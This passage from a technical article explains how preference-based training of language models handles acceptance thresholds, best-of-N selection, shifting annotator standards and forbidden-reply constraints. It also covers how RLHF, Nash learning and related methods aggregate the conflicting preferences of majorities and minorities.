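| Chosen over the refusal | 95% | 88% | 12% | – |
| Chosen when all four are available | 70% | 26% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Chosen when A is unavailable | – | 87% | 1.6% | 12% |

A developer can now see that the model should give B if it can't write A, and refuse if it can only write C. The last row assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Rho and Lee call a tolerable approximation here. That assumption may be wrong if the people who want A differ from everyone else.

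The zero point depends on which refusal annotators see. If the refusal put the user through to a pharmacist, it might score 1.5, and people would choose B over it only 38% of the time, even though B hasn't changed. Developers should therefore avoid combining different kinds of refusal into one option. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (2025) recommends modelling an alternative separately if it is much more or less desirable than the rest of the outside option, or if it is available only in some cases. In simulations, combining such alternatives could reverse the estimated order of preferences.

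Changing the share of rejections in the data also moves the zero point. Suppose annotators reject everything 10% of the time, and a developer repeats those records until they make up half the dataset. Under Rho and Lee's formula, every reply's score falls by ln 9, or about 2.2, so B would go from 2 to −0.2 and seem unacceptable. Discarding every rejection has the opposite effect. The outside option then never wins in the data, so nothing stops the model from scoring every reply as acceptable.

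### More tries, more bad replies

The lack of a zero point, a score that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, matters when a system generates several replies and shows the user the one with the highest score. If all of them are bad, the system still shows the one it scores as least bad. Rho and Lee explain that on hard prompts, where good replies are rare, generating more replies can make the result worse because the reward model has more chances to overrate a bad one.

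The test used a small model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and anything below 0 counted as unacceptable. A reward model learned from 10,000 simulated choices between two continuations and an outside option. As the number of continuations per prompt rose from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected continuation improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the reward model scored above zero rose from 104 to 210.

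To correct this, Rho and Lee raised the threshold as the number of replies grew. Let F(x) be the share of replies to hard prompts that score below x. For N replies, they chose the threshold τ so that F(τ)^N = F(0). This makes the chance that all N replies score below τ equal to the chance that a single reply scores below 0. The threshold was 0.26 for 4 replies and 0.75 for 32. Generating up to 32 replies in two batches of 16, and giving no reply if none reached the threshold, reduced the false acceptances to 63. Average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

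The researchers simulated choices that follow the logit formula, with a fixed value for the outside option, so the experiment shows only that the method works under those conditions. Real people may have different thresholds for the same prompt.

### Thumbs, approval ballots and "both are bad"

Developers can also ask for absolute judgements in other ways, each of which leaves something out:

| Method | What it records | What it leaves out |
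|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one reply is acceptable | Which of two acceptable replies is better |
| Approval ballot | Every acceptable reply on a list | The order of the approved replies |
| Pick one or reject all | The best reply, if any is acceptable | Whether the other replies are acceptable |
| "Both are bad" button | That neither of two replies is acceptable | Whether the loser of an ordinary vote is acceptable |

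KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which Kawin Ethayarajh and others introduced in 2024, trains a policy on replies labelled individually as desirable or undesirable. It pushes the implied scores of desirable replies above a reference point and those of undesirable replies below it. The reference point measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, not the user's acceptance threshold. Although KTO learns from absolute labels, a positive implied score doesn't show that a user would accept the reply.

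In Guo and colleagues' tests, KTO predicted the preferred reply 74 to 75% of the time, the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. But the data came from comparisons, so this isn't evidence about how well KTO learns from real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rho and Lee note that people in the field often treat the winner of a comparison as desirable. If a developer also treats the loser as undesirable, they will give that label to the short, correct ibuprofen reply after a comparison of A with B.

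On an approval ballot, a voter marks every candidate they approve of. If 88% of annotators approve of B, the logistic formula puts B 2 points above the threshold. However, voters who want to affect the result have a reason to draw the line between the leading candidates, and might withhold approval from an acceptable candidate to help a better one win. Annotators who judge replies for training have less reason to do this, but they might still draw the line wherever it best divides the replies in front of them.

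### Thresholds that move

If people's thresholds depend on what they are used to, an absolute label such as "both are bad" may be as relative as a comparison. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this using 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that hadn't changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Yet when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

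Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, since it also appeared on easy English prompts. A change in who was voting doesn't seem to explain it either, because the same voters became harsher over time. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote. The votes can't show whether people raised their thresholds or became better at noticing flaws.

In Rho and Lee's model, the odds of rejecting both replies are 1 / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), with scores measured from the threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.5 multiplies these odds by about 1.65, which matches the change in the 14 pairs. A reply 0.3 above the threshold in 2023 would then be 0.2 below it in 2024, so a developer who pools acceptance labels from both years is mixing two standards.

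Chen, Zheng and Zhu corrected for this drift by estimating the monthly change from other models' votes and subtracting it from each model's own change, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer checking whether a model has improved needs to adjust old labels in this way, but one deciding what to offer users now needs the current threshold.

People's threshold for accepting a reply might also depend on the other reply on the screen. If A makes B look poor by comparison, they might reject B next to A but accept it next to C. The closest test in the Arena data found that voters weren't harsher on a pair after seeing a stronger model in their previous battle. But "both are bad" is a verdict on two replies together, so it can't show how one affects the judgement of the other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking people to pick a winner and, separately, to say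 whether each reply is acceptable. A developer who did this could compare how often people accept B next to different replies.

### Limits that no score represents

The threshold for acceptable style or detail can reasonably shift with users' expectations, but few people would want dangerous medical advice to become acceptable because those expectations had fallen. Some rejections may be absolute, meaning no benefit to other users would justify giving the reply.

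A finite score can't express this, because a large enough benefit can raise the acceptable risk however low the score is. In the earlier example of a model that could either attempt A or play safe with B, a score of −19 for the dangerous reply C made the attempt worthwhile at any risk below 4.8%. If A were valuable enough to score 20 instead of 2, the acceptable risk would rise to 49%.

Giving C a score of minus infinity doesn't work either. Language models normally give every possible reply some probability, however small, so every policy would have an average score of minus infinity. A policy that gave the dangerous reply one time in ten would score no worse than one that gave it one time in a billion.

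A separate constraint avoids both problems. The developer trains the policy to

maximise the average score, subject to P(forbidden reply) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest rate they will tolerate. If ε is 1%, the model may attempt A only when the risk of C is at most 1%, whether A scores 2 or 20. For a fixed set of prompts, we could usually get the same policy by subtracting a large enough penalty from the forbidden reply's score. The difference is that a developer who sets a penalty has to accept whatever risk it produces, while one who sets a limit has to change the penalty whenever the benefits change.

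A constraint is not absolute, because its limit, ε, is above zero, and enforcing a very small ε can block many safe replies. Suppose one ibuprofen reply in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous replies but also blocks 1% of safe ones. It would block about 100 safe replies for every dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a dangerous reply is than a needless refusal, so the developer still needs some measure of preference strength to choose ε.

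Annotators would also have to label separately the replies that the model must never give, because people might vote "both are bad" whether two limericks are dull or two replies recommend a lethal dose.

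## When a mild majority outweighs a strongly opposed minority

A developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the usual training does this badly. Most users slightly prefer one reply, which a minority find deeply offensive:

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
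| Offensive reply | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Plain reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The plain reply has the higher average utility. But if each user picks between the two replies according to the Bradley-Terry formula, members of the majority pick the offensive reply 62% of the time (σ(0.5)), and members of the minority almost never do. The offensive reply therefore wins 56% of all comparisons, and a reward model scores it about 0.24 higher than the plain one. If the starting policy gives each reply half the time and the penalty for moving away from it is 0.1, training raises the offensive reply's share to 92%.

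The logistic curve causes the problem by compressing strong preferences. The majority's gap of 0.5 moves their win rate 12 points away from an even split. The minority's gap of 10.5 is 21 times as large but moves their win rate only 50 points, because a win rate can't fall below zero. Weighted by group size, the majority add 11 points to the offensive reply's win rate and the minority subtract 5. The result would be the same if the minority's utility were −10,000.

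With these preferences, the plain reply has the higher average utility once more than 4.5% of users find the other one offensive, but it wins most comparisons only once more than about 20% do. More consistent annotators would make this worse, since the offensive reply would win 90% of comparisons if everyone always picked the reply they preferred. If everyone's choices were 20 times as noisy, the offensive reply would win just under half, because the curve is almost straight near zero.

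### Why training follows the Borda count

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that pooled training ranks replies by their Borda count, or average win rate. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every reply any score. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is proportional to A's predicted win rate minus its observed win rate, averaged over its opponents. At the best score the slope is zero, so

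average of σ(r(A) − r(opponent)) = A's Borda count.

The left-hand side increases with r(A), and the opponents come from the same distribution for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Utilities affect the ranking only after the logistic curve compresses them into win rates.

The Borda count rewards broad acceptability more than deep support. Defenders see this as a way to find compromises, while critics say that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

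| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so training gives it the highest score. Strong support counts for too little here, just as strong opposition did with the offensive reply.

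Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count put the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. Average utility put "not at all likely" first.

Developers often compress the feedback further by collecting several judgements of each pair of replies and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote, a method known as the Copeland rule. The offensive reply would win every recorded comparison with the plain one.

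A real reward model can't score every reply independently. Luise Ge and others proved in 2024 that if scores are weighted sums of fixed features, a reply that every annotator prefers to another can still score lower. This can happen because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons too, and those can affect the total loss more than the unanimous pair does.

### Identical data from different populations

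Processing the same data differently can't fully solve the problem, because anonymous picks don't determine average utility. The 56% win rate could also come from a population in which everybody mildly prefers the offensive reply, by a utility gap of 0.24. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is unavoidable unless win rates rise linearly with the utility gap.

Shirali and colleagues show what a developer could do with more information about annotators. Suppose a representative panel of ten people judges the pair, nine from the majority and one from the minority. Each person's odds of picking the offensive reply are the exponential of their utility gap. If they choose independently, the odds of a unanimous verdict for that reply, compared with a unanimous verdict for the plain one, are

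exp(9 × 0.5 − 10.5) = exp(−6), or about 1 to 400.

Multiplying the odds adds up the utility gaps, so unanimous verdicts reveal the average gap. But only about one panel in 6,400 would be unanimous. The researchers prove that with more than three types of user, a loss that trains the policy directly on such panels can guarantee the right answer only if it ignores every split verdict.

In a test with three simulated types of user who wanted replies of different lengths, training on unanimous verdicts raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To create enough data, the researchers repeatedly drew the three users' picks for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. If the developer can identify the types, learning a separate reward model for each and averaging the scores would waste less data.

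### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a training method can fall short:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained policy.

Distortion is calculated with unlimited data, for the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means users could be getting twice as much utility on average.

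In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. A person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. (It is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty in RLHF.) If people choose a reply worth 0 over a reply worth 1 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

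(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. With β at 4.6, the limit is 2.34.

Suppose 1,000 people compare 100 replies. For 23 of the people, one special reply is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. For the other 977, the special reply is worth nothing and each of the rest is worth 0.01. The small group's strong preference balances the large group's faint one, so every reply wins about half of its comparisons against every other. Slightly different numbers would make the split exact. A developer can then find the special reply only by luck. Its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other reply, so the developer will probably miss a reply that is more than twice as good.

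Weak preferences have so much influence because the logistic curve is steepest at zero. Each unit of utility changes the win rate more when the gap is tiny than when it is large, and the limit of 2.34 is the ratio between the two slopes.

### A policy that no other beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and others introduced, can match this limit. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats on average, instead of scoring replies. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, that policy is the maximal lottery that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend.

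The proof needs only two facts. With β at 4.6, the chance that a person picks x over y is never more than

0.5 + 1.149 × u(x) − 0.49 × u(y),

where 1.149 comes from the curve's slope at zero and 0.49 from its average slope over the whole range. And the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging the formula over people and replies therefore gives

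1.149 × (average utility of the Nash policy) ≥ 0.49 × (best average utility),

so the distortion is at most 1.149 / 0.49, or 2.34.

The guarantees for RLHF, which has the same distortion as DPO in this analysis, are weaker. This table applies the paper's formulas when there is no penalty:

| People pick the worst reply over the best | β | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
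| 10% of the time | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 to 1.89 |
| 1% of the time | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 to 5.50 |
| 0.1% of the time | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 to 11.97 |

When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values reply C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while about five people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. If almost all comparisons involve C, then A and B lose almost every time, but B loses slightly less often and so gets a higher score than A. If the starting policy also hardly ever gives C, the trained policy effectively has to choose between A and B. RLHF chooses B, although A's average utility is about 220 times as high.

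This depends on a dataset full of replies that the policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting policy itself. If the developer chooses which replies to pair instead of drawing each one independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. The researchers warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena's rankings, since the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

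Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't protect the offended minority. When the only choices are the offensive reply and the plain one, the Nash policy always gives the offensive reply, because it beats the plain one 56% of the time.

The measured loss also depends on where we put zero. If we add 10 to everyone's utilities and divide by 11 to fit them between 0 and 1, the plain reply averages 0.95 and the offensive one 0.90, so the distortion is 1.06. If we instead set each person's less preferred reply to zero and divide by 10.5, the averages are 0.10 and 0.043, and the distortion is 2.33. People would pick the same replies in both cases. Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't provide.

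A guarantee for the whole population may also allow a large loss for some group within it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether a policy with access to a user's settings or history could achieve the same guarantee for many overlapping groups at once.

Additional information about each person can remove the limit. Echenique and colleagues prove that the distortion falls to 1 if the developer also knows how long each person took to respond and models those times correctly.

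### The sign estimator

Developers can also recover the order of average utilities if they make an assumption about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) first describes the bias in standard training. If scores are weighted sums of features, and the differences between paired replies follow a normal distribution, training recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of their picks, which is 0.25 for someone who picks each reply half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same reply 99% of the time.

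Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a user's weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence levels off as their preferences grow stronger. Similarly, the offended minority takes 5 points off the offensive reply's win rate however strongly its members object. Aouad and colleagues conclude that training ignores the users with the strongest preferences in the limit, but their formula implies that those users keep some influence.

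The sign estimator changes the loss to favor scores that rank the winner higher in as many comparisons as possible. Every mistake counts equally, whether the scores are wrong by a little or a lot. Because this count has no useful slope for training, the researchers replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve that they make steeper as training proceeds. The method needs no information about who made each pick.

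If utilities are symmetric around their average, the reply that wins the majority of comparisons has the higher average utility. Suppose two replies have the same average utility and, for everyone who prefers A by some amount, someone else prefers B by the same amount. Each reply then wins half the time. Raising everyone's utility for A equally makes A win more than half. Standard training can still get the order wrong under this assumption, because it fits one set of scores to the size of every win rate.

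For the offensive reply, the utility gaps are not symmetric around their average of −0.6. The majority's gap is 1.1 above the average, while the minority's is 9.9 below. The sign estimator would also choose the offensive reply, since it wins most comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested their method on 200 "digital twins", AI simulations of real people based on their answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one reply to another, for 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, averaged the functions to get the "true" preferences of the population, and generated picks for training:

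| | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between learned and true average preferences | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs where the learned order is wrong | 12% | 8% |

The angle fell by nearly 35%. The simulated utilities weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from its assumption. The method also did better than sorting the twins into two, three or five types, even though the sorting used information about which picks came from the same twin.

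However, the twins disagreed only mildly. Their chances of picking a given reply differed by 10 percentage points on average. The researchers found a larger advantage when they exaggerated these differences, but that isn't the same as adding a small group with extreme objections. A later version of *The Sign Estimator*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback. But predicting people's picks doesn't test whether a method finds average utility, since a model that ranked the offensive reply higher would still predict most picks correctly.

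### Comparing strength between people

So far the aim has been to maximise average utility, which requires a unit that means the same thing for everyone. People's picks don't supply one. As with the typo and the medical error, picks show only how large a gap is relative to a person's typical error. If the minority cared a tenth as much about the replies but made errors a tenth as large, their picks would be the same. Their real gap would then be 1.05 instead of 10.5, and the offensive reply would have the higher average utility.

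Lionel Robbins, the economist who argued that valuations only rank options, also thought that no observation could show whose satisfaction was greater. But people often compare how strongly they and others feel, for example when they give up a seat to someone in pain, and they can often give good reasons for their judgement. A developer who refuses to compare isn't neutral either, because the model still has to give some reply, and any choice puts one group's preferences ahead of another's.

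Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the conditions for lottery utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is a good argument for adding utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights, so someone who doubts that we can compare people's preferences can accept the theorem and still reject equal weights.

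### Putting everyone on the same scale

One response is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst reply is 0 and their best is 1. This gives everyone the same maximum influence and stops a few people with large utilities from dominating. But it assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. With just the two replies, the majority would give the offensive one a 1 and the plain one a 0, and the minority would do the reverse. The offensive reply would win by 0.9 to 0.1, as in a majority vote.

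The result also depends on which other replies are on the list. If we add a dangerous reply that everyone values at −20, the plain reply averages 0.98 and the offensive one 0.95, so their order reverses even though nobody's opinion of either has changed.

Rescaling makes more sense across a wide range of prompts. Someone who barely cares about this pair may care a lot about another, and using one scale for all of that person's answers would preserve that difference. It would still erase differences between people who care strongly about most prompts and people who care about hardly any.

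### Exaggeration and wealth

If developers average the strengths that people report, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 99 users each gain 0.5 from a reply and one user loses 0.5. That user can block the reply by claiming to lose 50, because the others' gains add up to only 49.5.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how designers of automated auctions deal with this problem: they estimate the most that each participant could gain by lying and train the system to make that gain small. But the search can miss the most profitable lie, so a system may look safe until somebody finds a better lie than the search did. The paper lists strategic manipulation among the field's open problems. A limited budget, as in quadratic voting, restricts how much people can exaggerate overall, but they can still move credits to the issues where they expect to have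 the most influence.

Ordinary comparisons limit exaggeration because each person gets only one vote per comparison, but they don't prevent it. A member of the majority who would normally pick the offensive reply 62% of the time could pick it every time. If they all did so, its win rate would rise from 56% to 90%.

Real payments discourage exaggeration, but they give more weight to people with more money. Suppose each member of the majority would pay 0.1% of what they have for the offensive reply, and each member of the minority would pay 2.1% to avoid it. For every 100 people, the totals are:

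| What each person has | Majority's total | Minority's total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has $5,000 | $450 | $1,050 |
| Majority have $50,000, minority $5,000 | $4,500 | $1,050 |

Preferences are equally strong in both rows, but wealth reverses the outcome. If the richer majority actually compensated the minority and still came out ahead, that would be a reasonable defence of payments, but training a model doesn't transfer any money. A developer could adjust for wealth or give everyone the same budget, but either would again require an assumption about how one person's preferences compare with another's.

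### Majority rule and protecting the worst off

These difficulties favour letting the majority decide. Majority rule gives everyone an equal say without comparing strengths, and with two options nobody can gain by voting against their real preference. Over many prompts, a person who loses on one may win on another. The proof behind the sign estimator also supports majority rule, since it shows that the majority's choice has the higher average utility when utilities are symmetric. But a small group with intense objections breaks that symmetry, and if the same people are always in the minority, their losses won't even out.

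Counting strength of preference can also produce results that many people would reject. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer an accurate answer about evolution and 10% find it deeply offensive. With the same utilities as before, leaving the answer out would give the higher average utility. A developer could exclude some objections or make accuracy a fixed requirement, but could not use any measure of strength to decide which objections to exclude.

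A developer might instead protect the people who would do worst. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with a reply worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first reply and 3 for the second. This product, known as Nash welfare (which is different from Nash learning), favours the more equal outcome. A max-min rule goes further and considers only the person who does worst. This would prevent a majority from imposing a terrible outcome on a few people, but it would also let one person's small loss outweigh a large benefit to everyone else.

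Shirali and colleagues prove that comparisons can't support either rule, because each person's utilities have an unknown zero point. In the offensive-reply case, max-min chooses the plain reply, since the offensive one leaves someone at −10. If we add 20 to both of the minority's utilities, their picks stay the same, but the majority are now the worst off and max-min chooses the offensive reply. The difference between the two average utilities is −0.6 either way. The proof is therefore a reason to use averages if comparisons are the only evidence, but it doesn't show that averages are fairer. A developer could collect evidence about what people find acceptable, or try to minimise the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, which would mean choosing the plain reply.

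Shirali and colleagues call the choice between such rules a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Some conflicts disappear if different users can get different replies. Giving the offensive reply only to people who like it would raise average utility to 0.95, compared with 0.5 if everyone got the plain one. This would require identifying those users, and mistakes would be harmful. The offensive reply would be worth the risk only if the chance that a user belonged to the minority was below 4.5%. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring replies to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.
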